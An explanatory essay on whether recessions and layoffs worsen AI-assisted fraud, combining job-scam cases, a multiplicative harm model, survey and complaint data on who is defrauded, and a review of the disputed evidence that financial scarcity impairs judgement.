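# How economic shocks could amplify the harms of AI-enabled persuasion and fraud

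## What is being claimed, and how fraud is measured

An economic shock is a sudden worsening of many households' finances, such as a recession, a round of mass layoffs or a surge in prices. AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which AI writes, speaks, translates, selects targets or runs the conversation. The question is whether economic shocks make AI-enabled fraud worse. Lisa Plaggemier, who directs the nonprofit National Cybersecurity Alliance, thinks they do. In *'My heart sank'*, a report on American job hunters by the news agency AFP, published by eNCA, she describes a "perfect storm" in which people compete urgently for fewer jobs while generative AI makes fake postings and interview scripts easier to produce. Her phrase covers two claims, and either could be true without the other. Hard times may make more people vulnerable to automated, personalised manipulation, and they may make each attempt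 do more damage.

Epic Games' *Today's layoffs* (2026), a note to staff dated 24 March, announced more than 1,000 job cuts at the company, which makes the video game Fortnite. Nick Russell, who was laid off, posted the news on LinkedIn. Within hours his inbox was full of recruiting messages, according to Entrepreneur's *He Was Laid Off, Posted on LinkedIn* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. One message offered a senior role that suited his background at another games company, Blizzard Entertainment. Blizzard did have the opening, but the recruiter was an impostor. People who run this scheme want personal data, or a fee for rewriting the applicant's CV. Business Today (2026) reported that Russell did some research and spotted inconsistencies.

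Neither article reports that AI wrote the message to Russell. The evidence of automation comes from another target, who writes the technology blog Global Nerdy and corresponded for weeks with a supposed recruiter about a job at OpenAI paying at least $230,000. The emails were in flawless corporate English until the paragraph about money, which was full of grammatical errors. The recruiter wanted three invented documents within 48 hours and said he knew a specialist who would prepare them for a fee. He then sent a forged list of rival candidates that still carried a ChatGPT watermark. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a related scheme in which a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate messages for a fake-job fraud. The company banned the accounts.

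Fraud is the part of this subject for which there are figures. It is a form of persuasion, which means changing beliefs or actions through communication. Persuasion becomes manipulation when the persuader deceives people or exploits a weakness. The fake Blizzard recruiter was manipulating, while a real recruiter who talks up a dull job is only persuading. A campaigner who lies to laid-off workers about who caused their layoffs is also manipulating, although no money changes hands and no agency counts the victims.

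### The harm equation

A simple product separates the ways in which a shock could raise losses from fraud:

**Total loss = people × approaches per person × chance that an approach succeeds × average loss per success**

The second term is exposure, the number of fraudulent or manipulative approaches a person receives in a given period. The third is susceptibility, the chance that a person complies with an approach they receive. Commentators who warn that a downturn creates "a wider pool of vulnerable people" could mean a change in any of the first three terms.

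They could simply mean that more people are in hardship. That alone doesn't change the total, because the people Epic laid off were already possible targets while they had jobs. It changes the total only if people in hardship differ from everyone else in the other terms.

Job seekers may be more exposed to scams than other people. Sarah Englade, a Houston recruiter whom scammers have impersonated several times, describes the scams as constant. People who post about a layoff or add an "open to work" banner are easier for scammers to see, as Entrepreneur pointed out. Vanessa Goodman, who works in technology sales, put an "open to work" hashtag in a LinkedIn post and soon heard from false recruiters for Microsoft and the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who steered her towards $800 worth of paperwork (Munis, 2026, *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they're costing Americans millions*).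 This can happen even if job seekers' judgment is no worse than before, because they are easier to find and now have a reason to be interested in a message about a job.

Higher susceptibility would be a change in the person. The woman AFP calls Nicole Becker went through two weeks of interviews and signed an offer letter. She broke off contact when the "employer" told her to buy a laptop and phone from a particular retailer and wait for reimbursement. Her case alone cannot show whether she would have gone that far in a better job market. Russell, Becker and the Global Nerdy author all appear to have avoided paying, so their stories are evidence about exposure but only weak evidence about susceptibility.

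The last term may well move the other way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that people who believe a fake security alert from their bank and move money to "protect" it suffer losses "often limited only by their available funds". A household that has already spent its savings has less to steal, although its losses can exceed its savings if it borrows. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers who offer their victims loans to encourage larger stakes. Still, counts and average losses can move in opposite directions. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private network that takes complaints about companies, found that employment scams were rising while the median loss had fallen since 2023 to $1,000, according to DRG News.

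An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. It compares a year in which 10,000 people have jobs with a year in which they do not.

| | In work | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches per person | 100 | 150 |
| Chance that an approach succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Successful frauds | 100 | 225 |
| Average loss per success | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total loss | $200,000 | $225,000 |

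Exposure and susceptibility each rise by half, so the number of successful frauds more than doubles, but total loss rises by only an eighth because the average loss halves. Counting victims would therefore show a much larger increase in harm than counting dollars. The dollar count also understates the injury, because $1,000 taken from a person with no income may be their rent money.

"Amplify" has a definite meaning here because the terms multiply. If AI doubled the number of approaches and a recession raised the chance of success by 50%, losses would triple, whereas adding the two increases would give two and a half times the original loss. This assumes the other terms don't change, which the table gives reason to doubt.

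### Three kinds of data and their gaps

No one observes the four terms directly. Researchers work from surveys, from complaints, and from the records of police forces and banks.

A victimisation survey asks a sample of the population whether they experienced specified crimes. It is the only one of these sources that reaches victims who told nobody in authority. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45 per cent of cases the victim complained to someone beyond family and friends, usually the seller or manufacturer. Fewer than 3 per cent of victims complained to any government body. Surveys also have weaknesses. People forget small losses and keep quiet about embarrassing ones, and a sample of a few thousand will contain only a handful of victims of any one scheme. The worst problem for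 the present question is timing, because the American recession of December 2007 to June 2009 fell entirely between the first and second of these surveys.

Complaint data count the cases that victims chose to report to an agency or firm. Most work on fraud and the economy relies on them because they arrive continuously, run to millions of records and often include a postcode. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) describes the steps before a fraud appears in the FTC's database, Consumer Sentinel. Victims must first realise that they were defrauded. Members of a pyramid scheme, for example, may instead blame their own lack of talent. Victims then look into their options and may complain to the company, which ends the matter if the company pays. Those still dissatisfied must know which authority to approach and think it worth the time.

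Police records start at an even later stage, when someone reports the fraud. Only 1.5 per cent of the victims in Anderson's surveys complained to a local authority, which could be a consumer agency or the police. About 12 per cent complained to banks, card companies or other payment firms. These firms' records also contain exact amounts and dates, which victims cannot supply from memory. But a bank has little information about the fraud when a customer pays in cash or gift cards, or moves money to a cryptocurrency exchange and loses it there. Banks also seldom publish their records in detail.

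### Why more complaints need not mean more fraud

Raval also treats the complaint rate as the victimisation rate multiplied by the likelihood that a victim complains. Suppose 1,000 people in a town fall for a fraud and 3 per cent report it. If the share who report it rises to 4 per cent, complaints rise by a third, from 30 to 40, with no additional fraud.

A recession could shift that share. Complaining is free but takes time, and Raval suggests that unemployed people may have more time to spare. He offers this as a hypothesis, to explain why his analysis includes local unemployment. He also argues that people who feel alienated from mainstream institutions are less likely to approach them, which could reduce complaints. A companion study used company records to identify the victims in nine enforcement cases, and found that those in Black and Hispanic communities were much less likely to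 complain than those elsewhere. A shock that fell mainly on such communities could do a lot of harm but add few complaints to the data.

The mix of frauds also affects the number of complaints, and here the bias probably does favour finding a link with hard times. In Anderson's surveys, around 20 per cent of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to a government body or the BBB, compared with less than 1 per cent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If a downturn moved 1,000 victims from weight-loss fraud to debt-relief fraud, complaints would rise from fewer than 10 to about 200, even though the number of victims stayed the same.

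Even a rise in total losses has to be broken down into the number of reports, the share of reporters who lost money, and the average amount they lost. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of reports to the FTC held steady, the share of reporters who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent, and total losses grew by 25 per cent, so the average loss among people who lost anything fell by roughly a tenth. These figures do not measure susceptibility, because most people who delete a scam message never report it.

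### Rising and falling with the economy

Economists call a quantity procyclical if it rises when the economy grows, countercyclical if it rises when the economy shrinks, and acyclical if it shows no clear relation to the economy. Elasticity measures the size of this relation as the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another. If employment in a county falls by 2 per cent and complaints about debt-relief fraud rise by 3 per cent, the elasticity of those complaints with respect to employment is 3 divided by −2, or −1.5, and the minus sign means they are countercyclical. The elasticity with respect to unemployment would be positive, and its size would also differ, because a rise in unemployment from 4 to 5 per cent is an increase of one percentage point but of 25 per cent.

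An elasticity near zero for total fraud complaints can hide opposite movements in different kinds of fraud. Suppose a county has 500 complaints about investment fraud, with an employment elasticity of 1, and 500 about job scams, with an elasticity of −1. If employment falls by 2 per cent, investment fraud complaints fall to 490, job scam complaints rise to 510, and the total stays at 1,000. Something similar may be happening in the United States, where total fraud complaints barely move with local employment, although some kinds rise in bad times and others fall.

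Long trends can also mislead. Reports of job scams to the FTC tripled from 2020 to 2024, and reported losses rose from $90 million to $501 million. Average US unemployment roughly halved over the same period, as the country recovered from the pandemic. These figures show that a fraud can grow very fast without a recession. They don't show that job scams grow because jobs are plentiful, since much else changed in those years.

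### The scale in 2025

Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports with the FTC in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and about $12.5 billion the year before. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion, or about half of the reported losses. Imposter scams, in which the fraudster poses as a bank, an official or another trusted party, were the most common kind, with more than a million reports and over $3.5 billion in losses.

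The FBI received fewer complaints (1,008,597) but recorded larger losses ($20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024). Its total includes losses from crimes against businesses, such as the $3.0 billion taken by criminals who broke into or imitated company email accounts. Investment fraud again caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion. About 2 per cent of complaints mentioned AI. AARP's *New FBI Report* points out that the two agencies' data overlap, so adding their totals would count some losses twice.

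Both are totals of what people reported. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC has estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, which would be nearly 16 times the reported figure. In a study summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put losses to online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the total reported to the FBI. Such estimates are a useful reminder of how much goes unreported, but they are little help in tracking change. The federation based its estimate on the FBI's data, and the estimate grew by 25.8 per cent in a year, almost exactly as much as the FBI's total. A change in people's willingness to report losses would therefore change the estimate,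 even if actual losses stayed the same.

Large losses also dominate the totals. In testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl, FTC official Lois Greisman told Congress that reported losses had risen nearly 430 per cent since 2020, largely because more people were reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Few people who have just run out of money can lose that much. In the FBI's data, the average loss per complaint was about $118,500 for investment fraud and about $14,700 for employment fraud. Employment fraud totalled $362.9 million, less than 2 per cent of all losses, so even if it doubled, the FBI's total would rise by less than 2 per cent.

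## Whether people in financial trouble are defrauded more often

To learn whether people in financial trouble are defrauded more often, researchers have to ask the same people about their money and about fraud, because totals of reported losses don't show victims' finances before the fraud. *Consumer Fraud in the United States, 2011* (Anderson, 2013) analyses an FTC survey that did this. Interviewers completed 3,638 telephone interviews with adults across the United States, in English and Spanish, between 28 November 2011 and 5 February 2012.

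The interviewers asked about 17 kinds of experience, such as paying for a work-at-home programme and earning less than half of what the seller promised, without using the word "fraud". The FTC had learned from its first survey, in 2003, that many people who had had such experiences answered no to a general question about consumer fraud. On this measure, 10.8 per cent of adults, or about 25.6 million people, were victims in 2011. The survey's main weakness is its 14 per cent response rate. Anderson weighted the answers to match the population, but weighting cannot correct the result if victims are more or less willing than other people to talk to a stranger on the phone.

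### Setbacks and debts

Of the survey respondents who had been through a serious negative event in the past two years, 15.8 per cent were victims of fraud, compared with 6.1 per cent of those who had not. Such events included a divorce, a death, a serious illness in the family or the loss of a job. Anderson then estimated the gap between people who were alike in age, race, income, education, debt, willingness to take risks and several other respects, and it shrank only a little, from 9.7 percentage points to 8.3.

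This question grouped job loss with other setbacks, such as bereavement, so the answers do not show how often people who had lost a job were victims. Of the respondents, 49.1 per cent answered yes, a share that Anderson found surprisingly high. Suppose a fifth of them had lost a job and were victims no more often than people with no setback. The share of victims among everyone who answered yes would still be 15.8 per cent if about 18 per cent of the others who answered yes were victims.

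Bereavement and divorce could also raise the risk of fraud for reasons that have little to do with money. FINRA Foundation's *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk* (2025) uses a theory from criminology in which a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who might step in. In fraud, that person is often a relative or friend who helps with financial decisions, and a death or divorce can remove them. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) found that 1.83 per cent of divorced adults were victims in a year, compared with 1.00 per cent of married ones. But divorce can also cut a household's income, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of losing that help either.

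Debt is a more direct measure of financial trouble. In Anderson's survey, 18.8 per cent of people who said they had more debt than they could handle were victims, compared with 9.6 per cent of those who felt they could handle more debt and 8.3 per cent of those with none. After the same adjustment for other characteristics, the gap between over-indebted and debt-free people fell from 10.5 percentage points to 3.9 and was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence of a link, but it does not rule one out, because only 374 respondents said they had too much debt and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

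The gap shrank partly because over-indebted people differed from others in ways that are also associated with being defrauded. Of people who had been through a recent setback, 19 per cent were over-indebted, compared with 6 per cent of everyone else. Of people very willing to take risks, 20 per cent were over-indebted, twice the share among cautious people.

Adjustment can also remove part of the effect being measured. If someone loses a job, runs up debts and then pays a fake debt-relief firm, the debt is part of how the job loss led to the fraud. Comparing only people with similar debts leaves out that part, which may make the effect of job loss look smaller than it is.

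Anderson reports that the unadjusted link with debt seen in 2011 also appeared in the 2003 and 2005 surveys. In its 2017 survey, the FTC again found more victims among people with high debts and among those who had recently been through a negative event.

### The kind of fraud matters

The links with debt and setbacks varied by type of fraud. The table shows the percentage of each group who were victims in 2011. Debt-related fraud covers credit repair, debt relief, mortgage relief and loans that require an upfront fee. Income-related fraud covers work-at-home programmes, business opportunities, pyramid schemes and offers of government jobs.

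| Kind of fraud | No recent setback | Recent setback | Could handle more debt | Too much debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any in the survey | 6.1 | 15.8 | 9.6 | 18.8 |
| Debt-related | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Income-related | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Weight-loss products | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Prize promotions | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Unauthorised billing | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

People with too much debt were victims of debt-related fraud about eleven times as often as people who could have handled more debt, and three and a half times as often as adults in general (1.9 per cent). They were only slightly more likely to be victims of income-related fraud, and no more likely to fall for a fake prize or pay a bill for something they had never ordered. This pattern looks more like people paying for help with a problem they have, although their higher rate of fraud involving weight-loss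 products doesn't fit that explanation. Had money worries made them easier to deceive about everything, all these rates should have been higher.

Debt-related fraud was also the only kind for which the link with debt remained statistically significant after adjustment. The estimate is based on only about 25 cases (6.7 per cent of 374 people).

Setbacks were associated with every kind of fraud, and the victimisation rate at least doubled in each row of the table. After adjustment, the largest gap was 2.5 percentage points, for unauthorised billing. Victims of this fraud pay a bill they receive without being persuaded to buy anything, and people in a crisis may check their bills less carefully. But the interviews could also have produced a rise across all kinds of fraud, if people who readily recall one bad experience also readily recall others.

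Income-related fraud was more common among people who were optimistic about their future income. Of those who expected their income to be much higher in three years' time, 2.9 per cent were victims, compared with 0.3 per cent of those who expected it to be much lower. The relation remained significant after adjustment. Someone who has just lost a job and expects to find another would also forecast a large rise from their present income, so the result does not show that pessimism during a recession protects people from job scams. Some victims may also have been optimistic because of the fraud, if they had paid for a business opportunity and still hoped to profit from it.

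About 3 per cent of people who expected a large fall in income were victims of debt-related fraud, as were 3.5 per cent of those who expected a large rise, but only 0.4 per cent of those who expected a slight fall.

### Why richer households can report more fraud

Low income alone is a poor predictor of who becomes a fraud victim. In Anderson's survey, 12.5 per cent of people with incomes below $20,000 were victims, compared with 13.4 per cent of those with incomes of $80,000 to $100,000. No income group differed significantly from the middle one.

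In England and Wales, the poorest households report less fraud. *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), uses Crime Survey data for the year to March 2025. It found that people in households with less than £10,400 a year had lower odds of being victims than people in households with £52,000 or more, after adjusting for age, sex, ethnic group, marital status, disability, education and occupation. ONS also described higher-income households as the most likely to be victims in the year to March 2018, when 8.2 per cent of adults in households on £50,000 or more were victims. But *Fraudemic* (Hyde and Wilson, 2023), a paper for the Social Market Foundation think tank, used another British survey and found victims spread fairly evenly across income groups between 2020 and 2023.

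The Crime Survey's figures for employment show a similar pattern to those for income. *Fraud*, a guide on the consumer website Choose, reproduces them for the year to March 2019. Among people in managerial and professional occupations, 8.6 per cent were victims of fraud, compared with 5.4 per cent of those in routine and manual work and 3.7 per cent of those who had never worked or were long-term unemployed.

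Card and account fraud could explain much of this. It made up about 2.4 million of the 4.2 million fraud incidents in the Crime Survey for the year to March 2025. Typically a criminal gets hold of someone's card or bank details and spends the money, and in 90 per cent of cases the victim had no contact with the offender. The risk therefore depends on how many cards and accounts a person has and how often they use them, and hardly on their susceptibility to deception. People with more money to spend probably use their cards and accounts more. The managers and professionals in the 2019 figures had a 6 per cent chance of suffering this kind of fraud, which is most of their total risk. American data on identity theft, which includes the misuse of existing accounts, show a similar pattern. Lohr's *Who Experienced Identity Theft in 2016* reports that 14 per cent of people in households with more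 than $75,000 a year were victims, compared with about 10 per cent of all Americans.

If this explanation is right, poor households should not appear safer in a survey that leaves out card fraud. Morgan's survey is close to that. It covered seven kinds of fraud, including fake charities, invented debts, bogus jobs and goods that never arrived, and counted only people who lost money and did not get it back. Households with incomes below $25,000 had the highest victimisation rate, at 1.51 per cent. The rate fell to 1.02 per cent in those with $50,000 to $99,999 and rose again to 1.34 per cent in those with $100,000 to $199,999. The difference between the poorest group and the middle one was statistically significant. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two surveys cover different countries and years.

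Which frauds a survey counts affects the overall rate even more than it affects the gradient. The FTC's survey found that 15.9 per cent of adults were victims in 2017, about 13 times Morgan's 1.25 per cent for the same year. The FTC counted frauds such as diet products that didn't work and charges that people had never agreed to.

Psychologists have found that poorer people are at greater risk of financial exploitation, a wider category that includes fraud. Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, surveyed 1,918 people in three studies and found the greatest risk among those who had both lower socioeconomic status and difficulty regulating their emotions. Socioeconomic status is a long-term condition, so this result doesn't show whether becoming poorer raises the risk. It does suggest that hardship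 may matter much more for some people than for others.

### Does hardship come first?

Anderson's interviewers asked how much debt people had at the time of the call and which frauds they had experienced in the previous year, so the debt could be a result of the fraud. This probably doesn't explain most of the link between debt and fraud, because an ineffective diet pill or an unwanted club membership is unlikely to push a solvent household into unmanageable debt. People who pay for debt relief must also have thought they had a debt problem beforehand, although a firm that takes their fee and does nothing leaves them worse off.

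When losses are large, it is harder to tell whether financial trouble came before or after the fraud. *Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Moray and colleagues, 2022) compared 62 older adults who had sought help after being exploited with 80 who had no such history. Interviews held after the exploitation cannot show whether financial stress made it possible or resulted from it.

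Another possibility is that something else makes people more likely both to fall into hardship and to be defrauded. One candidate is willingness to take risks. In Anderson's survey, 15.8 per cent of the people most willing to take risks were fraud victims, compared with 7.5 per cent of the least willing. Anderson adjusted for this using people's ratings of their own willingness and whether they had made risky purchases, such as buying from an unfamiliar company after a telemarketing call. Both measures are rough, so the adjusted link between hardship and fraud may still partly reflect risk-taking.

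Poor health is a second possible explanation, since illness can cost people their income and also make it harder to deal with a fraudster. In the Crime Survey, disabled people had higher odds of being victims. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining financial fraud against older adults* lists depression, anxiety and poor general health among the conditions associated with financial victimisation, but notes that it is not always known which causes which.

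Even a perfect comparison of poor and rich people would not show how a sudden loss of income changes a person's risk of fraud. An engineer who loses a well-paid job keeps her bank cards, her accounts and most of her shopping habits, so she is still as exposed to card fraud as a well-paid person. She also starts looking for work and may soon look for a loan, which could expose her to job and loan scams. Her risk could be higher than that of both engineers who still have jobs and people who have been poor for years, so it can't be inferred from the low fraud rate among the long-term unemployed in the Crime Survey.

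A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could measure the change. The simplest version compares two differences:

**Effect of job loss = change in victimisation among people who lost a job − change among people who kept theirs**

If victimisation rose from 8 to 12 per cent among people who lost a job and from 8 to 9 per cent among those who didn't, the estimated effect would be 3 percentage points. Subtracting each person's own starting point removes the influence of stable traits, such as a taste for risk, but not of things that change at the same time, such as an illness that makes someone lose both their job and their savings. Mass layoffs help with this problem because an employer that closes a whole site dismisses healthy and sick workers alike.

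Such a study would need a very large sample. If 3 per cent of a panel of 10,000 people lost a job in a given year, that would be 300 people. At the overall rate in Anderson's survey, only about six of them would be victims of debt-related fraud, far too few to detect even a doubling with confidence. Existing panels may also follow the wrong people for this purpose. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* uses the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, to predict who will later be defrauded. The predictors are measured before the fraud, as they should be, but many of the participants have retired and so cannot lose a job.

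### What a loss does to a household without savings

Even if poorer people aren't deceived more often, each fraud may harm them more, because the same loss takes a larger share of their income. In the Crime Survey for the year to March 2025, 70 per cent of the incidents in which victims lost money cost them less than £250. A loss of £250 is more than a week's income for a household on £10,400 a year, but a quarter of a week's income for one on £52,000. The average loss in Morgan's survey, $1,090, is more than two weeks' income for an American household on $25,000 a year.

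How much a fraud harms a household depends on its savings as well as its income. A household with savings can pay its bills as usual and rebuild its savings later. One without savings has to cut spending, miss a payment or borrow. If it borrows £250 to cover the loss at 40 per cent a year and repays the loan in twelve equal monthly instalments, it pays about £57 in interest, so the fraud costs it nearly a quarter more than the fraudster took.

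Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of the money a household can spend, so each halving of that money does the same harm. On that assumption, losing £250 out of £500 does more than 13 times as much harm as losing £250 out of £5,000. The exact ratio comes from the formula, not from observing victims, but any plausible formula would give a large one.

Victims' chances of a full refund depend on the type of fraud. Victims in the Crime Survey got all their money back in 85 per cent of the card and account frauds that cost them money, but in only 48 per cent of consumer and retail frauds and 40 per cent of other kinds, which include advance fee fraud, where the victim pays up front for a promised job, prize or inheritance. If more of the frauds that poor households meet are ones banks don't refund, these households may be less likely than rich ones to recover what they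 lose, even if they are defrauded less often. Even a full refund can arrive after the rent is due, and a victim who borrows to cover the shortfall may become over-indebted. Over-indebted people had by far the highest rate of debt-related fraud in Anderson's survey.

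## Whether shortage of money impairs judgement

One possible link between hardship and fraud is that worrying about money makes people worse at noticing when something is wrong. The idea draws on the scarcity hypothesis, which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out in a 2013 book. Financial scarcity means having, or feeling that one has, too little money for one's needs, and the feeling matters most in this theory. Some people with little money feel they are getting by, while others with more feel they can't make ends meet (Hilbert, 2024, *Decisions under Financial Scarcity*).

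Supporters of the theory that shortage of money impairs judgement argue that it makes people do calculations for everyday choices, so that even a trip to the dentist means working out which bill can wait. These calculations, and the worry that comes with them, hold a person's attention on the most urgent money problem, an effect supporters call tunnelling. That leaves less attention and working memory for everything else, a loss they call the bandwidth tax. Someone in this state may borrow to pay this week's rent and neglect what the loan will cost next month. By extension, a job seeker preoccupied with the rent might not notice that a recruiter's email came from an odd address.

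Yet the theory also predicts that scarcity sharpens judgement about money. De Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, cite studies in which people short of money were more likely to notice hidden taxes and thought more carefully about what else they could buy. A fake loan is about money, but the theory doesn't make clear whether a person who is tunnelling would examine it more or less closely. Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, argue that nobody can refute the theory until its supporters specify which decisions fall inside the tunnel. Otherwise they can attribute every good decision by a poor person to focus and every bad one to neglect.

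### The original experiments

Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2012) used computer games to simulate poverty in the laboratory. In Angry Blueberries, 68 players fired blueberries at targets, and each point they scored improved their chance of winning a raffle. "Rich" players had 150 shots (15 per level), while "poor" players had 30 (three per level). Some players could borrow shots from later levels, giving up two later shots for each one they borrowed.

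Poor players took longer to aim than rich players. When they could not borrow, they scored 2.31 points per shot, compared with 1.67 for the rich. When they could borrow, they borrowed 24 per cent of their budget, compared with 2 per cent for the rich, and their score fell to 1.77 points per shot. The researchers concluded that scarcity had focused the poor players on the shot in front of them and made them neglect the downside of borrowing.

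Mani and colleagues (2013) studied people who were poor in real life. According to the online chapter *Scarcity*, they asked visitors to a New Jersey shopping mall to imagine that their car needed a repair and to consider how they would decide whether to pay for it. The visitors then solved Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. When the repair cost $300, rich and poor people scored about the same. When it cost $3,000, poor people did worse, by the equivalent of 13 to 14 IQ points, while rich people did as well as before. Nobody had to pay for a repair, so the researchers attributed the drop to worries brought on by the larger sum.

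They also tested sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when money was tight, and again afterwards. The farmers did worse before the harvest on tests of reasoning and of cognitive control, the ability to suppress an automatic response. But other things also changed between the two tests. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) notes that preparing for a harvest can cause stress and loss of sleep, and that people may improve on a test simply because they have taken it before.

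### How the findings held up

Wicherts and Scholten (2013) argued that the mall result appeared only when Mani and colleagues split people into rich and poor, and not when they treated income as a continuous variable. This is a serious objection because, if money worries impair thinking, the impairment should grow as income falls, and an analysis of actual incomes should detect this more easily than a comparison of two groups. Mani and colleagues replied by pooling three of their experiments, and the effect returned. Pooling is a legitimate way to gain statistical power, but an effect of 13 IQ points should be detectable without much power.

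Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) tested low-income American households before and after payday and found no difference in cognitive function, willingness to take risks or the quality of decisions. Before payday, people did show a stronger preference for getting money soon, which may be sensible for someone who has run out of food. Payday is a weak test of an economic shock, though, since people who know their wages will arrive on Friday may not feel much poorer on Thursday. Farbmacher and colleagues (2021) searched the same data for groups that might be more sensitive and did find an effect among people under 30 or over 70 with very low incomes.

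Researchers have replicated the behaviour seen in the blueberry game, but they disagree about its cause. Tho Pesch and colleagues showed that poor players scored more per shot because they took only the easy shots. The first shot on a level earned 2.81 points on average, the third 1.80, and a rich player's fifteenth only 0.69, since few targets remained by then. On the first three shots, which everyone could take, rich and poor players did about equally well.

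Borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only when they had used up their shots for a level with targets still standing, which happened to poor players on 45 per cent of levels and to rich players on 2 per cent. When they could borrow, rich players always did, and poor players did 69 per cent of the time. In the harm equation's terms, poor players were more exposed to bad loans but, if anything, less susceptible to them.

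In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies drawn at random from those that cited the 2012 paper and could be run online. Each repeat had two and a half times as many participants as the original. Only four gave a statistically significant result. In 16 the effect was smaller than in the original, and in six it was in the opposite direction.

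Three of the four successful replications involved people making financial or consumer decisions after the researchers had made them feel short of money. FORRT's *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making* summarises one of these, in which about 500 people took part and the reported effect accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in how much they borrowed. Because fraud involves financial decisions, these are the most relevant findings to have replicated. But people with less money have good reasons to decide differently, so a change in their financial decisions is not necessarily a sign of worse judgement.

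Cash transfers allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose at random who gets the money. Szaszi and colleagues studied one such programme in Liberia in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before anyone knew the results. According to Szecsi and colleagues, whose authors include Szaszi, the Liberian study did not consistently reproduce the effect, and neither did cash-transfer studies in the United States and Canada. The Liberian data did suggest that money affects working memory more than the ability to suppress a response. Kaur and colleagues (2025) found more support for the effect in India, where workers who received nearly a month's wages early made fewer attentional errors than those still waiting for their pay.

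### Two meta-analyses with different answers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Both recent meta-analyses on this subject use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a g of 0.1 corresponds to 1.5 IQ points. In the table, a positive number means that people with less money did worse.

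| Estimate | Hedges' g | 95% interval | In IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Almeida and colleagues, without adjusting for education | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.58 | 6.5 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, adjusting for education | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Szecsi and colleagues, all studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Szecsi and colleagues, cash transfers | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Szecsi and colleagues, before and after payday | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.0 |
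| Szecsi and colleagues, before and after harvest | −0.03 | −0.48 to 0.40 | −0.5 |

The two teams asked different questions. De Almeida and colleagues gathered 256 results on 111,852 people, many from studies that simply compared poorer people with richer ones. Poverty can cut schooling short, and poor schooling can lower both test scores and income, which is why adjusting for education removes more than half of the gap in scores.

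Szecsi and colleagues included only studies in which people's actual finances changed before the test, which left 26 results for their main estimate. They found the evidence inconclusive, since the data were only 1.35 times as likely if an effect exists as if none does. For cash transfers, the data were about eight times as likely if an effect exists, but this ratio changed a good deal with the method of analysis.

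The larger estimate comes partly from experiments, which can separate cause and effect. In de Almeida and colleagues' model comparing study designs, the gap is about 0.36 in experiments but almost vanishes in correlational studies that adjust for education (0.33 minus 0.32). Some of those experiments asked people to imagine being short of money, a method that often failed in the audit by O'Donnell and colleagues and that Szecsi and colleagues excluded. De Almeida and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, whereas Szecsi and colleagues found moderate evidence that small studies had inflated the average.

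For a recession, 0.43 is the wrong number, because losing a job does not undo a person's schooling. The causal estimate of 0.06 is more relevant but may be too low. Most of the studies behind it measured the effect of receiving money, often too little to lift people out of poverty. None followed people through an unexpected loss of most of their income. Debt may also matter in its own right. Ong and colleagues (2019) found that poor people did better on cognitive tests after a programme paid off some of their debts, and that clearing more separate debts helped more.

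### From test scores to scams

Even a small effect on attention could matter for fraud, because fraud succeeds with only a few of the people it reaches. Suppose that alertness is normally distributed and that the least alert 5 per cent of people approached comply. If hardship lowered everyone's alertness by 0.06 standard deviations, about 5.6 per cent would comply, an increase of one eighth. A drop of 0.15 would raise the share to 6.7 per cent, and a drop of 0.43 would raise it to 11.2 per cent. These figures favour the hypothesis, because they assume that compliance depends only on what the cognitive tests measure.

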